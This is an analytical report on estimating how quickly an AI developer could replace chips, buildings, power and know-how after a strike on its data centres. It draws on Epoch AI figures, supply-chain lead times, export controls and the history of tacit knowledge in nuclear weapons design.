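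Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can differ.

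Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if it takes three months to get a chip running, or about 12 million if it takes six. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The totals for 2025 are therefore far too low for late 2026, but the proportions have probably changed less.

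### Chips the project already controls

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
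| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mainly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

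OpenAI's figure is fairly well supported, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used. Anthropic's figure is based largely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

One strike would affect these developers very differently. One of them had about 470,000 H100e at a single campus, or 40% of its total, and would have kept some 720,000 without that campus. Another had about 550,000 H100e in two data centres and would have kept only about a tenth of its computing power without them. Because the first developer rents from several companies, it also has contracts and working software with each of them already, so it could ask for more chips without negotiating and adapting its programs from scratch.

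However, a project that rents from several providers may still have all its computers in one place. Epoch AI's researchers were examining one company's data centre when they found sites belonging to two other companies in the same business park. If a project rented from all three, its contracts would suggest that its computers were spread out when they were in fact close together. Even sites in different countries may be within reach of the same enemy, as Kong found when it moved from the Emirates to Bahrain.

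The surviving chips will also be in use already, so the project would have to stop other work to move its interrupted training run onto them. Research is the obvious work to pause, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Pausing experiments would let the project keep training its current model but would set back the next one.

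A project that loses research chips in a strike can replace them with chips that were serving its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and the other half for inference. Suppose a developer with the same division has a million chips, and bombs destroy 400,000 of the 500,000 it uses for research. If the owner is willing to stop serving customers altogether, the developer will have 600,000 chips for research, 20% more than before the strike, even though it lost 40% of its total.

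This would be very expensive for a company, because customers' payments help it rent its chips and many customers would not come back. A government that wanted the project to succeed could cover the loss, but it might be one of the customers. Developers also can't reassign every chip that runs their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips it uses for this equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own total. OpenAI probably can't move these chips to research without Microsoft's consent.

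### How much of a country's computing power is in the largest sites

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest sites, all in the United States, accounted for 4.4 gigawatts and held the equivalent of about 4.85 million H100 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The five largest sites use 28% of the database's power capacity, so they would hold about 13% of the world total if the other sites get as much computing out of each watt. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The five sites would then hold about 18% of the American total, and the largest alone about 5%. Uncertainty about the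 database's coverage alone means the five sites' share could be anywhere from 12% to 31%.

If these estimates are roughly right, losing all five sites would leave the United States with about four-fifths of its AI computing power. A single project could lose a far larger share, because its developer may have most of its chips at one or two of these sites. Analysts can estimate how concentrated a country's computing power is more easily than they can for a project. Rental agreements are secret, so Epoch AI often does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. Epoch AI also leaves out many sites smaller than 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power that an attacker would find hard to count.

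The concentration of computing power does not seem to be rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. But the world's stock of chips also roughly tripled in 2025, so the largest site's share of it has probably not changed much.

### Chips that belong to other companies

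Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power. They used much of it for other purposes, such as renting chips to thousands of businesses and running the software that chooses which advertisements and videos people see. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business.

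In an ordinary market, a bombed project would have to outbid these other users. Chips were scarce in the spring of 2026, and the hourly price of renting one had risen by around 30% that year. Even so, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of another. The deal shows that a project that needs a large intact cluster may be able to rent one even from a rival. But xAI had newer chips to move its own work to, and owners may be less willing to rent out their data centres when they fear losing more of them to bombs.

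A government could also requisition the chips and give them all to one project, which might cancel much of the delay. Diverting the chips Instagram uses to recommend videos would do little harm, even for a year. It would be harder to take chips from banks, hospitals or the armed forces, so a realistic estimate should exclude some of the national stock.

The project's software also limits which chips it can use. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different low-level programs, and engineers can take months to make a large training run efficient on an unfamiliar type. Anthropic already uses all three. OpenAI has mainly used Nvidia chips, so it would have fewer replacements it could use immediately, even if the government gave it first choice of the remaining chips.

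Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 there were also between 4 and 8 million H100e of chips that had been bought but not yet switched on. Some may still have been with server manufacturers. The project might persuade or compel the owners to send it these chips, but it would need a surviving building with enough power and cooling to run them.

### Whether scattered chips can train one model

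Chips are much more useful for training when they are close together. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of the data. At each step, every group calculates proposed corrections to the model's weights. The groups then average these corrections and adjust all the copies in the same way before starting the next step, so one slow connection delays every chip.

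Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion weights, each step takes 20 seconds, and the corrections take up 2 bytes per weight. The sites have to exchange 2 terabytes after every step. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction, this takes 27 minutes, so the chips would be idle almost 99% of the time. A line a thousand times faster would take only 1.6 seconds, and the chips would be idle about 7% of the time. The distance between the sites matters little, since a signal crosses a continent in a small fraction of a second.

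Companies that own such fast lines can already train a frontier model at several sites. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously across multiple data centres, on several groups of 8,960 chips each. The chips spent about 93% of the time on computation. Most of the remaining 7% was lost to hardware failures and recovery from them, so the figure does not show how much the distance between sites slowed training. Google has not published how far apart the data centres were. A bombed project could copy the method only if its surviving sites had similar connections.

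A project with slower lines can synchronise less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If the two sites in the example exchanged changes every 500 steps over the slow line, they would train for 2.8 hours and then wait 27 minutes, leaving the chips idle 14% of the time. The idle time would be shorter if the software compressed the changes or sent them while training continued.

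However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing. Google researchers later tested models with at most a few billion weights and found that this penalty grew with the number of separate groups but shrank as the models got larger. That is promising for a large project, but nobody has published a test on a frontier-sized model.

Publicly reported training runs over ordinary internet connections are still modest. INTELLECT-1, an early example from 2024, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines at a time on three continents. Its chips were computing 96% of the time when all the machines were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 its developers described the run as the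 largest of this kind so far and reported that the chips were computing about 94% of the time.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. These runs are good evidence that a project can train over slow connections without wasting much of the chips' time, but weaker evidence that it could finish a frontier model this way, because the runs used few chips and the figures leave out any loss in how much the model learned.

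Very small sites could not take part. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold the equivalent of a full checkpoint, and for a model with a trillion weights, storing that alone would fill the memory of 175 H100 chips. A site would need many more chips than that to keep up with the others.

Small sites can do other work, though, such as running separate experiments. They can also help with the later training of a model, much of which consists of letting the model attempt problems and then adjusting its weights according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, so scattered chips can produce them and send the results to a central cluster. A bombed project would probably put its main training run on its largest surviving cluster and use the scattered chips for this other work.

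An estimate of the delay should therefore count chips at less than their full computing power when they have to work together at a distance. In the invented example, the 50,000 rented chips lose no efficiency from being in different places. At 85% efficiency, the delay would grow from 4.7 months to 5.7.

### Renting abroad

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a data centre's location does not necessarily show who uses its chips, since many systems are available over the internet. Chinese companies are the best-documented users of computing power in other countries. They have had good reason to look abroad because American export controls prevent them from buying many of the best chips for use at home.

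In the usual arrangement, a cloud company outside China buys the chips, installs them in a third country, and rents them to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers there, and carrying the drives avoided sending a huge amount of data over the internet.

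Some arrangements are much larger. The same newspaper reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a regional cloud company. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, they would provide about 90,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. The Malaysian contract alone could therefore add nearly 5% to a national stock of about 2 million H100e. No reliable public figure exists for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad in total.

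As of April 2026, American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud services outside China, according to Epoch AI. The controls mainly cover where chips go rather than who uses them remotely. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

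In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of computing power to most countries, which would have limited how many chips foreign cloud companies could rent out. The Trump administration has since rescinded it (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the government control remote access to chips the way it controls exports, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law.

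The present rules on renting foreign chips are a poor guide to what would be allowed after an attack. If the United States had carried out or supported the strike, it could try to ban such rentals within days. An analyst estimating the delay for a Chinese project should therefore count foreign chips only where the host country and the cloud company would probably resist American pressure.

### What host countries would have to check

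About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside both the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's figures. At the end of 2025 this would have been about 3.6 million H100e. If the countries that host four-fifths of these chips joined a coalition to deny them to a bombed project, about 720,000 H100e would remain outside it, more than SpaceXAI used at the time. Most of those chips would have other users, so the project could not rent them all, but a fairly small gap in the coalition might still let a determined project recover.

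Cloud companies within the coalition would have to identify their real customers. The name on a contract may belong to a local subsidiary or to a company that sublets the chips. Cloud companies would have to check existing contracts as carefully as new ones, since a careful project would have rented foreign chips before it was attacked. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A coalition would need similar checks and reports from cloud companies everywhere.

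A count of rented computing power would also have to add up what each customer used. A provider can see how many chips a customer has reserved, for how long, and how much data moves between them, even without reading the data. A customer that runs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a model. But a project could rent a few hundred chips from each of fifty companies, use them for experiments or inference, and look like an ordinary customer to each company. Governments could notice this only if the companies shared their records.

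Finally, the coalition would need to know where the chips were. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. A host country that inspects only the data centres on its official list could miss many chips.

A coalition could probably stop most large rental contracts, because few companies own clusters of tens of thousands of modern chips and such clusters are hard to hide. It would be much less able to stop small ones. The project would therefore find it difficult to train a new frontier model abroad, though it might well keep running a finished one.

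Host countries also have their own interests. The United Arab Emirates made a deal in 2025 that would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and Egan notes that the security measures were still being developed. A government that has spent billions on data centres to rent them out will not be eager to turn away large customers, unless it fears losing access to American chips.

### States with few chips of their own

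The United States could replace lost chips from its own stock far more easily than any other country. Suppose a strike at the end of 2025 destroyed 500,000 H100e belonging to one project. The United States held 72% of the 20 million H100e sold by then, so a US project could have replaced its loss with under 4% of the country's remaining stock of about 13.9 million. China held about 10%, so a Chinese project would have needed a third of the country's remaining 1.5 million.

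The Chinese figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share that Chinese companies own at just over 5%, while Epoch AI found that 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance was in China in May 2025. These estimates measure different things, and the first may miss many smuggled chips. The project would have needed every remaining chip in the country if the true share was 5%, but only a fifth of them if it was 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public. China may therefore have more computing power available than outsiders can count.

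Chinese sites also seem to be smaller. A Huawei data centre that Epoch AI examined in November 2026 had about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site. An attacker would destroy fewer chips per site in China, but the project would find it harder to replace them from elsewhere in the country.

Most other states have much less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and a single European government could requisition only the part on its own territory. American companies own many of Europe's data centres and might stop serving a project that Washington opposed. If Washington supported the project, it could arrange for American companies to lend the project chips. A small state with a willing ally might therefore recover its computing power sooner than China could, despite having far fewer chips.

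## Estimating how fast chips, buildings and power are replaced

A project that can't rent enough computing power has to buy new chips and find a building, electrical equipment and electricity for them. It can work on all of these at once, so the slowest task sets the date. For electricity it can also take whichever comes sooner, a grid connection or its own generators. The time until the new chips are running is therefore

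*R* = max(*C*, *B*, *E*, min(*G*, *S*)) + *I*,

where *C* is the time needed to get the chips, *B* the building, *E* the electrical equipment, *G* a grid connection and *S* on-site generation. *I* is the time needed to install the chips once everything else is ready. If the chips take three months and the power takes twenty, it makes no difference whether the chips arrive a month early.

### How long Nvidia needs to make 100,000 chips

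Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power that the main chip companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of chips it sells, so outsiders have to estimate that number from revenue and chip prices.

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. Part of this came from networking equipment, but Epoch AI finds that computing products have made up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, which would be about $88 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300, Nvidia's main chip in late 2025, at $38,000 to $49,000. The newer Rubin chips presumably cost more. At an average price of $40,000 to $80,000, Nvidia would have sold 1.1 to 2.2 million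 chips in the quarter.

Nvidia would then need four to eight days to make 100,000 chips. Production figures from August 2025 support this estimate. Nvidia's partners were making about 1,000 racks a week at the time, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Says Rubin Is in Fab, Eyes H2 2026 Volume*. A rack usually holds 72 chips, so 100,000 chips would have taken about ten days.

Production is also growing. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of this growth comes from faster chips, since TrendForce (2026) expected high-end GPU shipments to rise by only about 26% in 2026. A project that lost 100,000 H100s could replace their computing power with about 40,000 B200s.

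### Who would have to wait

Nvidia would not normally send one customer a full week's output. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, so any chips for the struck project would come out of other customers' orders.

Suppose the government told Nvidia to give the project a fifth of its output until the project had 100,000 chips. This would take three to six weeks. If Nvidia's other customers shared the loss, they would get 5–9% fewer chips than expected that quarter. The largest cloud and internet companies would bear a little over half of the loss, because they account for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If the government spared them, smaller cloud companies and other businesses would lose 10–21% of their deliveries. Sparing the largest companies might make sense if the struck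 project rented its chips from one of them.

Replacing one large cluster would therefore be a small order for Nvidia, but replacing several might not be. The five largest American sites have 4.85 million H100e, equivalent to about 1.9 million B200s. Replacing them would take two and a half to five and a half months if Nvidia devoted its entire output to the order, or between one and a little over two years if it devoted a fifth. Replacing them with faster chips would take less time.

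A project might also replace its chips from existing stock. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably because it hoped to sell them in China. Such a stock could supply an American project within days of a strike, but the project couldn't count on Nvidia having one at the time.

### Why extra chips take longer

Nvidia's output would rise slowly even if the project offered double the price, because each chip passes through several factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC then joins the dies and memory using CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging.

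Epoch AI assumes that a chip reaches the customer about ten weeks (range eight to fourteen) after TSMC finishes the logic wafer. Packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment. Making the wafer usually takes three months or more. An order that starts with a blank wafer would therefore take roughly five to eight months, even if every factory gave it priority. The project could save most of this time by taking over chips already in production for someone else.

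Epoch AI estimated that four American chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower share for packaging, 80–85%. Either way, a government could get more logic dies by taking factory time from phones and laptops, but most of the packaging and memory it diverted would come from other AI chips. Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

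Packaging was also scarce again in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, both packaging and production of the most advanced logic chips were still in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it was 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Press estimates for 2026 range from over 106,000 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*) to over 130,000 (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*). Both articles forecast at least 200,000 in 2027.

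Tom's Hardware reports that new packaging tools take up to eight months to arrive, while Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports at least seven to nine months. If installing the tools takes two months, and packaging and shipping the chips takes two more, a project that needed new capacity would wait about a year. Nvidia does not publish how long its customers wait, so a year is a reasonable high estimate for an ordinary order placed during a shortage.

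### From 122 days to more than four years

The fastest known build of a large cluster is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it built the cluster, which started with 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days in 2024. It used a former appliance factory, so it already had walls, a roof and an industrial site. The local grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The 122 days show how fast a determined company can fit out an existing building when it has the chips and a temporary source of power. They do not include the years others spent building the factory and its connections.

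Developers who start with an empty plot take longer. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre to the cloud company Nebius within four months, using prefabricated parts. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate from company statements and satellite images that it took ten or eleven months. Late deliveries accounted for about two months of the delay. The shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took much longer, and in mid-December workers were still installing chillers for half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call the overall pace very fast by the industry's standards.

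They also say that a data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to delivery. A campus that Oracle is planning in New Mexico shows how one missing piece can hold up all the others. It was to run on gas turbines, but air pollution caused problems for the first permit applications. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less, but these also need gas, and the pipeline had no approved route. The state had refused to let it cross public land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

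### Electricity and electrical equipment

According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts and a B300 at about 1.4. A site with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, and one with 100,000 B300s needs about 280. A project that lost 100,000 H100s could restore the same computing power with 40,000 B300s, which would need about 112 megawatts instead of 140.

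Published waiting times for the equipment vary widely. *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* (Adra, Geyer and Dahl, 2026) says that transformers, switchgear, generators and specialised cooling equipment can each take over 24 months, while developers often plan to build in 18. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that transformer delivery times have stretched from under a year to over four. Elsewhere it says only that they exceed two years, so four years looks like a bad case. Knuhtsen and colleagues give a wait of more than a year for most critical equipment. Some manufacturers have no free production slots for three or four years.

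Grid connections can take longer still, with waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so many developers now plan their own power plants. Catherine Hunt Ryan, an executive at the construction company Bechtel, called power the binding constraint on AI infrastructure in a talk summarised in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026). But generators are scarce too. Some data centres want turbines derived from jet engines, and those ordered in 2025 are due between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

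### One schedule

The table applies these figures to a cluster of 100,000 chips. The low column assumes a suitable empty building, electrical equipment taken from other sites, and government priority for everything. Its total is Colossus's four months, and the split between tasks is a guess. The high column assumes ordinary orders and a site where no work has begun.

| Task | Low (months) | High (months) |
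|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 12 |
| Building and cooling | 3 | 18 |
| Transformers and other electrical equipment | 3 | 48 |
| Grid connection | 3 | 84–120 |
| On-site generation | 3 | 60 |
| Installing the chips | 1 | 2 |
| **Time until the chips run** | **4** | **62** |

The installation times come from Nvidia, which says its largest customers took about a month to put Rubin systems to work and about two months for the previous generation. Less experienced customers might need longer.

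In the high case, the project waits 60 months for its own generators, because a grid connection would take even longer, and then spends two months installing the chips. Priority for chips alone would save no time, because the chips would be ready four years before the power and would be outdated by the time it arrived.

The high figure is a poor forecast for an important project, because few people running one would wait that long without looking for another site. Recovering as fast as the low figure would take preparation and luck. The invented project got back to 100,000 chips in nine months, which would be possible with a nearly finished building but optimistic for an empty plot.

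### The dispute over late projects

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how many of the scheduled dates for new American data centres were realistic, so looking up those dates may not be a reliable substitute for these calculations.

In April, Bloomberg published figures from the research company Sightline Climate, which other outlets took to mean that developers would delay or cancel half of the year's new capacity. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Sightline compared the roughly 12 gigawatts due to open in 2026 with the 5 gigawatts it found under construction. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, reached a similar conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites a Financial Times report, SynMax looks for stages such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews. It judged about 40% of the projects to be at risk of delay,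 with major ones likely to miss their dates by more than three months. In early April, it saw six cleared plots at a Texas campus planned for ten buildings, and signs of construction on one of them. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy said their projects were on schedule.

Knuhtsen and colleagues examine satellite images and official filings for each site and make their own estimates of when it will open. Over six months, their forecast of the capacity the largest companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and their forecast for buildings that these and other companies rent changed by less than 5%. They say Sightline counted many projects that had no permits, financing or equipment, and missed much of the real construction. By their count, only two companies had more than 5 gigawatts under way.

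All three research companies sell their data, and the developers have investors to reassure. SynMax compares construction with the developers' promises, while SemiAnalysis compares it with forecasts that had already discounted those promises. Many projects could therefore miss their announced dates without much change in the total that SemiAnalysis expected. A forecast based on what has been built at each site is more useful than a list of announcements, both for estimating replacement times and for forecasting what would have happened without a strike.

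### What a priority order can shorten

A government at war can put one project's orders ahead of everyone else's. In the United States, the government has usually done this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it require companies to fill defence orders before commercial ones. The companies can pass the same priority on to their suppliers.

Such an order would help most where the project was waiting behind other customers. If a manufacturer had no free slots for three years, the government could give the project the next transformer of the right type. Queues for electricity may be even easier to shorten. In April 2026 the operator of the Texas grid had requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that 311 of those belong to projects that are unlikely to be built. A government could move the struck project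 ahead of those projects.

The government could also shorten permits and contract negotiations, usually under other legal powers. A July 2025 executive order already speeds up federal permits for data centres and opens federal land to them. In New Mexico, emergency powers might have settled the pipeline's route in days instead of months, but workers would still have had to lay the pipe.

Manufacturing time is harder to reduce. A priority order doesn't move silicon wafers through a factory faster, and newer chips need more testing. Nvidia's Blackwell generation reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Expanding a factory that makes electrical equipment takes two to three years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends a strategic reserve of important grid components, which would save manufacturing time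 after an attack.

Skilled workers are also scarce. Hunt Ryan estimated that a 1-gigawatt data centre may need more than 5,000 of them at the peak of construction, and construction executives already report shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. A government could move workers from other sites and pay for extra shifts, but it could not train thousands of electricians in a few months. Giving one project priority would therefore slow others, and priority would help less as more projects received it.

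American law also has limited reach abroad. The US government can tell Nvidia which customers to serve first, but TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would probably have to agree before these companies gave an American project special treatment.

### Why unfinished sites matter more than the destroyed one

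The quickest way to replace a destroyed data centre is usually to take over one that someone else has nearly finished. Its owner may have ordered the transformers years ago and already have workers on site. Even Sightline's low count of 5 gigawatts under construction equals nearly eighteen sites of 280 megawatts each. If one of them could open in six months, the struck project could resume then, and the owner of that site would have to wait for another building.

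Before rebuilding at the destroyed site, workers would have to clear debris and check what remained. Amazon was still replacing its damaged infrastructure in the Gulf after nearly eight months. If the site's grid connection and permits both survived, the owner might rebuild there sooner than it could build on an empty plot, though probably not sooner than it could move into a half-finished building elsewhere.

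An unfinished building must also suit the chips. At a campus in Denton, Texas, changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems forced the developer, Core Scientific, to redesign part of the infrastructure, which contributed to a delay. A project that took over a building meant for older chips might have to make similar changes or ask for older chips.

An analyst estimating the replacement time should therefore begin by listing the sites that could open within about a year, with the power available at each, the equipment already delivered and the type of chip the site can cool. The time to rebuild the destroyed site matters only if there are too few sites on the list, or if their owners or the government refuse to let the project use them.

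### If chip production stops

All the chip figures so far assume that the factories keep working. If a war or natural disaster stopped advanced chip production, the project could still take chips from warehouses and other users, and perhaps finish some that were partly made. After that it would have to wait for the factories to recover or for someone to build new ones.

New chip factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, more than three and a half years later. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. Its first factory in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months. Both projects had help from experienced staff in Taiwan and from equipment makers that were working normally. Factories built to replace a large share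 of the world's production would have neither advantage if the same disaster had affected both groups. They would also need special machines that only a few companies make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

Packaging might recover sooner, but still slowly. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, agreed to make one of the parts that TSMC needs for packaging, and it expects to increase production in the first half of 2028. The research company DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of the high-end AI chips shipped in 2027, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Some designers are preparing to use Intel's packaging as well, including Google, which plans to do so for a new chip in the first half of 2028. After a disaster, a design that already worked with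 two suppliers would be much easier to keep in production than one that engineers still had to adapt.

While production was stopped, the world would still have its existing chips, which last several years. A struck project could take a larger share of them, but the total would no longer grow. The effect on the delay depends on how fast the project would otherwise have expanded.

China is already partly in this position. American export controls limit chip sales and, since December 2024, have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. Those customers therefore had some in reserve.

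Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million. A cluster of 100,000 B200-class chips provides 250,000 H100e. At those rates, replacing it would have taken about eight days of Nvidia's entire output or almost six months of Huawei's. A Chinese project could shorten the wait by taking chips from other users, smuggling them in or renting them abroad. It might also find power and equipment more easily than an American project, since China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel. Getting chips would therefore probably take a Chinese project the longest, while an American project would more likely be waiting for electricity.

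## Judging how much know-how is kept

While a bombed project waits for chips or electricity, its researchers can carry on with whatever computing power remains. Their progress depends partly on how much know-how the project has kept. Some of it is written down, for example in code, papers and experiment logs. Some is practical skill, such as an engineer's sense of which odd signals in a training run mean trouble. A growing part is in the project's own models, which now write code and run experiments for the staff.

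Written knowledge and the models survive if copies exist elsewhere, although the models are useless without chips. Practical skill survives if the people who have it survive and keep using it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully put into words. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual. People pass such skills on by working together, and lose them if they stop practising. If every state stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, a state that later wanted them would have to reinvent them, even if it had all the old documents.

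Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), comes from the first bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years the laboratory had some 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found it impossible.

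Very few people had these skills. One nuclear weapons designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. In 2005 the head of the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons told Slate, in *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, that the laboratories' remaining designers who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus.

States that obtained another country's design still needed years to build a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master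 it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to this evidence. Most of these states had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium at the same time, so a lack of skill can't explain all the time they took. The designers may have stressed their own judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had, which suggests that tacit knowledge mattered less for that step.

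### Whether AI skills would be lost

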